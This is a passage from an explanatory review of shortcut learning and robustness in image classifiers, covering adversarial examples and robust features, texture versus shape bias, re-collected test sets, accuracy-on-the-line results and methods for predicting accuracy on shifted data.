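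When two patterns both fit every training example, only the researcher's intention makes one of them the right answer. If every car has a 0 above it and every truck has a 1, the labels could just as well be names for the digits, and a network that reads the digits has learned a correct rule for that dataset. This applies less when the training data contains exceptions, as in Waterbirds, because the labels then follow the bird and not the background.

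Researchers who build a dataset may not control all of its cues. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tested its measure of availability on Waterbirds and found that most of the landbirds acted as an additional, unplanned shortcut. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another one, so a third cue may go unnoticed in a dataset built around two.

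## Experiments with altered images

Experiments with planted digits and pasted backgrounds show which of two chosen cues a network relies on more. Researchers can also investigate cues they didn't plant by altering an ordinary photograph and checking whether the network's output changes. Some alterations are too small for people to notice, while others remove or replace something obvious, such as an animal's fur or outline.

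### How to make an adversarial example

Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, but an attacker can hold the weights fixed and change the pixels instead. The chain-rule calculation used in training also gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker moves the pixels a small step in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, pulls the image back toward the original if the two differ too much, and repeats.

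On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues limited the change to each image to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 values, so a change of this size, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Their network classified 95.25% of the test images correctly before the attack and none of them after it.

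Their theory attributes this to a mismatch of scale. The attacker's limit treats all pixel values alike, whereas a good classifier gives a large weight to any measurement that differs reliably between the classes, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose a classifier has two independent, normally distributed measurements of each picture:

| | Average in each class | Standard deviation | Weight in the best classifier |
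|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement 2 | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.05 | 40 |

This classifier is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change the input by 0.2 can move measurement 2 from one class's average to the other's, which cuts the accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only measurement 1 would be right 84% of the time without the attack and 79% with it. In the theory, robust training acts as if the low-variance measurements varied more than they do, so it gives measurement 2 less weight.

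### Keeping only what a robust network uses

If the vulnerability comes from features in the data, removing those features from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove them directly, so they used a robustly trained network to filter them out.

To make a new frog picture, for example, the researchers recorded the activations in the robust network's last hidden layer while it processed a real frog picture. They then took a random training image, perhaps of a ship, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They labeled the result "frog". Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of the ship didn't help predict the label. In principle, only the features that the robust network represents still did.

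The researchers trained a new network on the altered images with standard training and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure but used an ordinary network to filter the images.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
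| Ordinary, on images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network never encountered an attack during training, but it withstood small changes about half the time. The control shows that the filtering procedure alone doesn't produce this robustness. The results were the same when the new network's architecture differed from the filter's, so the images weren't just a coded copy of the filter's weights. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on how the network was trained.

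A large gap remains between the third row and the second. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 8/255, the robustly trained network was right 61.6% of the time and the network trained on filtered images 2.0%. Most of the attacks that fooled it also changed the answers of other networks trained the same way, which suggests that these networks had again learned brittle features in common. When the researchers used the network trained on filtered images as a filter, the images it produced looked like those from an ordinary network.

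Their explanation is that a dataset doesn't determine how a network computes a feature. A network can build a robust feature, such as the shape of a frog, from many small patterns that each help to predict the label. A new network trained on the filtered images can use those small patterns separately.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

For their other dataset, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used the new class as its label. To a person, the images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "frog".

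In one version of the training set, the new class was chosen at random. In the other, a fixed rule moved every class one place along the list. Dog, frog and horse are consecutive in CIFAR-10's list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog was labeled "horse". New networks were trained on each version and tested on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on the original test set |
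|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% |
| Altered images, labels moved one place | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the last training set, every picture labelled "frog" showed a dog, and every visible frog was labelled "horse". A network that had learned from what people can see would call a real frog a horse and score close to zero. Only the tiny alteration connected the training pictures with the correct meaning of "frog", so for the network to recognise real frogs, the alteration must have contained something that real frog photographs also contain.

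The information about frogs originally came from correct labels, because the network used to make the alterations was trained on them. But that information could reach the new network only through the alterations. If the alterations had exploited only accidents in the first network's weights, the new network would have learned to detect those accidents, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs.

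In the fixed-rule training set, visible and invisible cues both predict the labels perfectly, as in the experiments with planted cues. On the test images the two disagree, and the network's answer matched the invisible cue at least 43.7% of the time. The random version gives a higher score because its visible features are uninformative, whereas in the fixed-rule version they count against the right answer. The random version is a slightly less strict test, because its alterations might include faint traces of visible features. The machine-learning researcher Gabriel Goh found that these traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

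The experiment also worked on a nine-class version of ImageNet, with accuracies of 87.9% and 64.4%. These are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories in this version are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the classes, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

The brittle features are real patterns in the sense that they predict labels on new images from CIFAR-10. They might not predict labels on photographs from other sources, and they could still be artefacts of the kind Buckner describes.

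Shared patterns also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset.

### Alterations that contain no pattern

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He changed the attack so that it had two aims: to make one network give the wrong answer, and to keep the answers of other, identically trained networks correct. Such alterations exist, and they contain nothing useful for recognising real objects. Crawford and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment on CIFAR-10:

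| New labels | Ordinary attack | Attack that spares the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Moved one place | 33.4% | 7.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new networks did no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They replied that their claim depends only on there being brittle, predictive features, since a network free to use these features will remain vulnerable whatever other weaknesses it has. This reply answers the objection to their experiment, but it doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from each cause.

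Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much attacks on one network also affect others. For each successful attack, they showed the original and altered images to four other networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They took the difference between the four networks' average outputs for the two images and divided it by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration changed these networks' outputs as much as swapping the image for a real member of the other class would. A score near 0 means that the alteration affected only the attacked network, so the attack probably exploited a flaw peculiar to it.

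| Largest change to any pixel value | Scores below 0.10, ordinary training | Scores below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Flaws of a single network therefore account for most of the weakest attack's successes but almost none of the strongest attack's. Larger changes to an image evidently make it easier to imitate another class.

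The last column supports the idea that these are two separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. It greatly reduced the share of single-network flaws, but the average change needed to manipulate the features that the networks share stayed at 0.38. Robust training raised that figure to 1.61. (These two figures use the same measure of size as Ilyas and colleagues' limit of 0.5.)

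Small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes also affect the two kinds of altered images differently. After an ordinary attack with a limit of 16/255, 95.1% of the altered images kept their wrong classification under these changes. With the attack that did not transfer to the other networks, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, so the cut-off of 0.10 is just for convenience. All five networks had the same architecture and training data, so their measure can't distinguish a flaw common to every network of that design from a pattern in the data. They tested only CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers.

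### Parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggested that many brittle features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to marks in the photographs that have nothing to do with the animal. A network can respond to a tiny alteration as it would to whiskers, even if a person would see nothing catlike in it.

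To separate these possibilities, they trained a network on altered images with random labels, so that it should have learned only brittle features. They then tested it on images filtered by robust networks. If the brittle features were unrelated to anything a robust network uses, the filtering should have made them useless, and the network should have scored 10%. On CIFAR-10, it scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, depending on how robust the filter was.

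A stricter version used labels changed by a fixed rule, so that any visible features the network had learned would push it towards wrong answers. The network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. Springer and colleagues treat this as a lower limit, because they would expect a score below 10% if brittle and robust features didn't overlap. The overlap seems to be real, but given these scores it could be a small part of what the network had learned. The filter can also leave behind brittle patterns that a robust network happens to respond to, which is close to what Crawford and colleagues later found in filtered training images.

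Their other results suggest that the features different networks share are the slightly robust ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test images filtered by another ordinary network, 79.9% of those filtered by a network trained to resist very small changes, and 56.3% of those filtered by a much more robust network. Adversarial examples made with a slightly robust network also fooled other networks more often, especially when the aim was to produce a particular wrong answer.

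The invented cue B could have been either fine fur or a mark left by a camera. Springer and colleagues' results make it more plausible that at least some brittle features are like the fur.

### Texture against shape

Alterations that people can see raise the question of which visible properties networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) proposed that texture matters more to convolutional networks than overall shape. One of their reasons was that models restricted to small patches of an image could still recognise ImageNet objects, even though they couldn't use how the parts fit together. The usual assumption was that convolutional networks build up to whole shapes, which fits Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of detectors.

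They tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a later study that used the same test, describes a set of 1,280 images, with five for each pairing of 16 shapes and 16 textures. If a network is shown the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" counts as a texture answer, and any other answer counts as neither.

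Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture. They made a version of ImageNet without the usual link between texture and class, and networks trained on it performed better on images with some kinds of damage. The bias therefore came at least partly from the training images. The bias also fits the earlier finding that networks tend to use whichever predictive cue is easiest to extract.

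The usual score in this test can be misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five high-performing networks on computer-generated objects with conflicting textures. When the objects had no shading to show depth, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so texture made up 44% of the answers that matched either cue. A much worse network that identified the shape in 3.5% of trials and the texture in 2.7% would get the same score.

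People in that study identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers told people which of the two to name, while the networks had to respond to both at once. But people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' accuracy on shape and texture combined, so this difference in instructions doesn't explain the gap.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* makes the same criticism of relative scores and adds that a network can use both cues. Its test uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged to show two different objects. A network passes only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone.

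In 2025, Burgert and colleagues disputed the texture account. They suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of making them compete, and concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape. Local shape is the form of small stretches of edge, such as the curve of an ear, regardless of how they are arranged in the whole animal.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a cat's outline always adds 2 to a network's score for "cat". Its fur adds 4 in the half of the photographs where the fur is in focus, and nothing in the rest. The network recognises the cat if the score is at least 1.

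| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the fur | The score is always 2, so the network is always right |
| Remove the outline | The score is 4 or 0, so the network is right half the time |
| Combine a cat's outline with sharp elephant skin | If the skin adds 4 to "elephant", the network always answers "elephant" |

The removal test shows that this network depends on shape, while the conflict test shows that it prefers texture. Both descriptions are correct, because the removal test measures how much accuracy depends on a cue in the photographs used, and the conflict test measures which cue determines the network's classification when both are strong.

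Removing a cue doesn't always show whether the network uses it. If two cues are each enough to identify a cat, the network may use both and still give the right answer when one is missing. No alteration removes exactly one property, either. Blurring away a cat's fur also blurs its ears, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change.

### The shape of the whole object

Networks seem to be much worse at global shape than at local shape. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, compared ordinary animal silhouettes with versions that kept the local features but disrupted their arrangement. They concluded that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to the arrangement.

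A larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed its overall outline.

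None of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. Networks trained on images together with text behaved more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most of the networks failed, describing cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grids or chain mail. These errors show that the networks responded to the details instead of the outlines, since crossword puzzles and chain mail also consist of small repeated elements. dpa-AFX reports that people did better than the networks but not by how much, so it's unclear how far behind the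 best networks were.

The results of He are compatible with those of Burgert and colleagues. A network that recognises a cat by the curve of its ears uses local shape, and it will fail when crosses replace the curve, even though the cat's overall outline remains. The results are also compatible with Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, since a field of crosses is a texture as well as a collection of small shapes. All three fit a network that relies on small patterns and makes little use of how they are arranged. The disagreement is over whether those patterns are better described as texture or as local shape, and therefore whether "biased towards texture" is a fair summary.

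Different training may reduce this weakness. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and over a thousand models on images of objects whose outlines were broken into disconnected fragments. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most models performed close to chance. But models trained on more data were better at joining the fragments, and training specifically on such outlines made models favour shape more. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision has a similar effect.

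The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. A system can evidently recognise familiar things well without a general ability to perceive shape.

### Altered images and ordinary use

An altered image can show that a network's answer depends on something the alteration changed. But the size of the effect isn't enough to estimate how often the network will be wrong in use.

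Robust usefulness is defined by the worst case over all permitted changes to an image. Adversarial examples are chosen to be that worst case, while ordinary changes, such as camera noise, are not. In a linear classifier, for example, a change of a given size affects the score most when each pixel value changes in proportion to its weight. A random change of the same size typically has about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of that effect on a CIFAR-10 image.

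Suppose a linear classifier gets an image wrong once it is changed by 0.25 in the worst direction. An attacker allowed to change the image by 0.5 can easily do this. Random noise of size 0.5 typically moves the image only about 0.009 in that direction, less than a twenty-fifth of the distance needed. Real networks aren't linear, but this is why one network can score 95.25% on ordinary test images and 0.0% under attack. The 0.0% means that every test image has a misclassified image close to it, but it doesn't measure how often a camera will produce one. If someone is trying to fool the network, accuracy under attack is the relevant measure, because the attacker decides which images the network receives.

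Experiments with visibly altered images, like those with planted cues, measure a network's error rate on such images but not how often the images occur in practice. No real cat has elephant skin, for example. The amount that any kind of picture adds to the overall error rate is its frequency multiplied by the error rate on it. If a network misclassifies 80% of silhouettes, these errors add 0.08 percentage points to its overall error rate when one picture in a thousand is a silhouette, and 40 points when half of the pictures are.

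Even the 80% may not carry over to real scenes. He's team pointed out that people fall back on rough silhouettes in fog, at dusk and when something blocks the view, all of which matter for self-driving cars. The experiment used solid black shapes on plain backgrounds, but a car in fog may have visible headlights and is usually on a road, so a network might recognise it from cues that the experiment removed. Fog might also hide the local details that the network relies on while leaving enough of the outline for a person to recognise the car. Finding out which happens more often would require tests on photographs taken in fog.

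## Results on newly collected data and in practical use

To find out how often a network will be wrong in use, researchers have to collect new inputs and count the errors. The best-known test of this kind used new inputs that were meant to be like the original ones in every other way.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. As in the original project, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected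 the ones that showed a given kind of object.

The team then ran existing classifiers on the new images without retraining them. All of them did worse.

| Classifier | Original test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an ordinary deep network | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random features that are never trained | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
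| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, an older method without a deep network | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images it typically moves the accuracy by no more than a point. Another suspect was overfitting to the test images, since researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on them. If that were the cause, the later designs should have gained little on the new images. In fact, they gained more there than on the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the results roughly fit the formula

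new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%,

so each extra point on the original images went with 1.69 extra points on the new ones. On ImageNet, the figure was 1.11. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on either. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they would not have noticed an overfitting penalty that was the same for every classifier.

The most likely explanation is a distribution shift that the researchers introduced despite their care. They identified a possible cause in a photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of the class. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set and checked by hand that the labels in all three were correct.

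| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor detail of data cleaning therefore changed the accuracy by about 14 points. The first row is odd, though, because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, and the matched images should therefore have been no harder.

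Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that most of this puzzle was statistical. A frequency measured with about ten workers is noisy, and matching noisy measurements can introduce a bias. For example, if three-quarters of the candidate photographs have a true frequency of 0.6 and the rest have 0.8, then about 76% of the photographs that exactly seven out of ten workers pick have a true frequency of 0.6. The average true frequency of the picked photographs is therefore about 0.65, not 0.7. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points.

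Most of the accuracy drop on new ImageNet images seems to come from photographs that people are also less likely to accept as examples of the class. CIFAR-10 may be different, because when Recht and colleagues tested people on its images that the networks classified least accurately, people's average accuracy was about the same on the new images as on the old ones.

Neither study identifies a feature responsible for the lost accuracy. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses as possibilities, but didn't test them. They found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist tiny alterations to images lost about as much accuracy as its score on the original images would predict, so this training evidently gave no protection against the shift to new images.

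### The relation between familiar and shifted accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in a much wider range of data. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples from the training distribution and on examples from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points usually lay close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

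| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs with the same ten labels | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, region with the lowest accuracy | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
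| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |

The lines are straight only on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, going from 97% to 98% is a larger step than going from 60% to 61%, which is reasonable because going from 97% to 98% removes a third of the remaining errors.

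Training for longer or on more CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on shifted ones. Kernel machines, nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Deep networks' learned features made them more accurate on the shifted images, but only by about as much as their accuracy on familiar images would predict, so the features gave them no extra robustness to these shifts.

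Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the skill minus the difficulty, and the accuracy over the whole test set works out as

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Take σ = 1 for both, with an average difficulty of 0 on the old images and 0.5 on the new ones:

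| Skill | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 96.1% |

The better classifiers lose fewer points, as they did on CIFAR-10. However, the model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. If one network relies on snow and another on ears, a single scale of difficulty won't fit both.

Miller and colleagues' own theory helps to show when that matters. It covers linear classifiers and two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite averages, μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. (Here μ is a list of numbers, one per input dimension.) The shift multiplies the averages by α, multiplies the standard deviation by γ, and moves the averages a distance β in some new direction Δ. If z is the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale, the accuracy after the shift is

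z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) × (the overlap between Δ and the classifier's weights).

The overlap ranges from −1 to 1. If Δ is random, the overlap is typically about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, as with the random noise described earlier. The second term is then nearly zero, so all the classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

For example, take a classifier with 95% accuracy, α = 0.7, γ = 1 and β/σ = 2. A shift in a random direction lowers its accuracy to 87% or 88%, while a shift directly against its weights lowers it to about 20%. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a line when the new source differs from the old one in ways unrelated to what the classifiers use. Shortcuts break that condition because training has put weight on the property that the shift changes.

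Unlike Ben-David and colleagues' bound, these lines let researchers predict how much accuracy a model will lose. But the lines were measured on particular sources, and researchers need labelled examples from a new source to find out whether it has a line and where that line is.

### When the relation fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of images of breast tissue in which the task is to detect tumours. The test images came from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor training on ImageNet first removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. This looks like underspecification in a practical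 task. The experiment doesn't show which features the failing models relied on.

Another exception has a clearer cause. When the researchers added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the line accounted for 93%. Noise of equal strength in every direction is large compared with the natural variation in an image's finest details, so a classifier that relies on those details may well lose more accuracy than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

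In these cases, accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on the new source. A model with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on the new source, as in the earlier example with two invented cues.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar (in-distribution, or ID) data had lower accuracy on new (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data. They warn that many studies of robustness use accuracy on familiar data to decide which models to keep. On such datasets, those studies discard the most robust models before testing them on new data, so they can't discover the inverse relation.

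Wrong labels are another possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied training data that contains both mislabelled examples and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something that sets that example apart, which can be a nuisance feature. The weights it puts on nuisance features may do little harm on familiar data but cause errors when those features change. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower limit on the resulting error for linear classifiers, and found that wrong labels and nuisance features together can reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reported a weaker effect, in which a misleading correlation in the training data bent the line into a moon shape.

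These results might still describe unusual datasets. A straight line on most standard tests has often been taken as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, dispute this inference. They argue that averaging over a mixed test set can hide a reversal, as in this invented case:

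| | Ordinary new images (80%) | Images where a shortcut misleads (20%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 90% familiar accuracy | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Model with 95% familiar accuracy | 95% | 45% | 85% |

The second model is better on average but clearly worse on a fifth of the images. To look for such groups, Salaudeen and colleagues evaluated thousands of models and used an algorithm, OODSelect, to search the shifted test sets for examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set.

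A search through so many possible subsets will turn up some reversals by chance, so finding one isn't strong evidence. The size of these subsets is better evidence, as is the fact that their examples have something recognisable in common. The researchers also separated out examples that are simply hard to classify. They wrote in the preprint that the positive relation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

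*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, on which Salaudeen worked with Sanmi Koyejo, makes the related criticism that many of the benchmarks contain no shift that makes a useful shortcut harmful. Ordinary training then does as well as methods designed for robustness, because the test never penalises shortcuts. If this is right, the lines are real but provide little evidence about shortcuts. The argument doesn't establish that harmful reversals are common in practice. That depends on where people deploy a network, and no collection of benchmarks was assembled to represent those settings.

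### Predicting accuracy without labels

An organisation that wants to use a network in a new place often has plenty of inputs from that place but no labels for them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating the network's accuracy there without labels.

One method of predicting accuracy on new images uses the network's confidence. Suppose a network classifies 90% of familiar images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all the familiar images. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 75% of the new images, the method predicts 75% accuracy on them.

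*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when networks' accuracies on two data sources lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with a similar slope. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can find this second line without labeling the new data and use it to predict accuracy there.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method by how well it ranked the models on a dataset, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the right order). They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

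| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Re-collected ImageNet images | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Breast tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
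| Waterbirds on land backgrounds | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificially damaged data, which is also what earlier studies had mostly tested them on. Some of the high scores are less impressive than they seem. On the re-collected ImageNet images, the models' ranking barely changed, so their original accuracy alone would have predicted it almost perfectly. A method can also rank models correctly but predict the wrong accuracies.

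In the last two rows, the test set is the group on which models trained in the usual way do worst. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the failures on such groups. In their example, a network has learned to associate blond hair with women, so it confidently classifies blond men as not blond. The confidence method then counts these errors as probably correct. Agreement has the same weakness, because two networks that both rely on the background will make the same mistake on a waterbird in a forest. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, agreement was too high when the training data contained a misleading correlation.

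To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by object category, such as dog or guitar, so that the groups did not depend on a strong shortcut. Five methods that they could apply to single categories worked reasonably well there. The methods seem to fail because of the shortcuts rather than the small size of the groups, but a warning would be most useful when there are shortcuts.

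Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, assess robustness from the connections inside a network. They multiply each activation by the weight that the next layer gives it, and record how often the result is large for images of each class. Two classes count as well separated if they use very different connections. For one ImageNet network, the average separation was 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.064 on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The average was 0.012 for a network trained on random labels, close to the 0.008 for an untrained one.

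This is evidence that training on real labels organises the network by class, and that this organisation is much weaker on unfamiliar images. But the renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so part of the difference might come from the choice of classes. The measure also doesn't show which properties of a painting the network handles poorly.

Methods that flag unfamiliar inputs have a similar reliability problem. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that no score was best everywhere. In convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the leading classes worked best when the new images were similar to the training images, while scores based on the geometry of the representation became more competitive as the images grew more different. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier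 could predict which scores would suit a network by measuring its last layer on the training data.

### Models trained on images from the web

CLIP is a family of networks that learn by matching images from the web to their captions. These networks can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a written description of each class. They do unusually well on sketches, cartoons and other images that networks trained on ImageNet often misclassify. The reason could be that CLIP models have learned more robust features, or that their training data included many sketches and cartoons.

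Miller and colleagues ran a small test of two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version. Both lost slightly less accuracy on the re-collected images than the trend for networks trained on CIFAR-10 predicts. Ordinary ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 exceeded that prediction by more. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, which favours patterns peculiar to that collection. Even the ImageNet networks were less accurate on the re-collected images, which suggests that those images are also somewhat harder.

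Miller and colleagues' results with wildlife cameras and satellite images fit the idea that networks do better on new data if they have already seen similar conditions. On the wildlife photos, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data than networks trained from scratch. On the satellite images, both groups followed the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from above.

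Controlling the training data is the direct way to separate the two explanations. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed images from a large web collection until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are, then trained CLIP on what remained. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images can't fully explain CLIP's accuracy.

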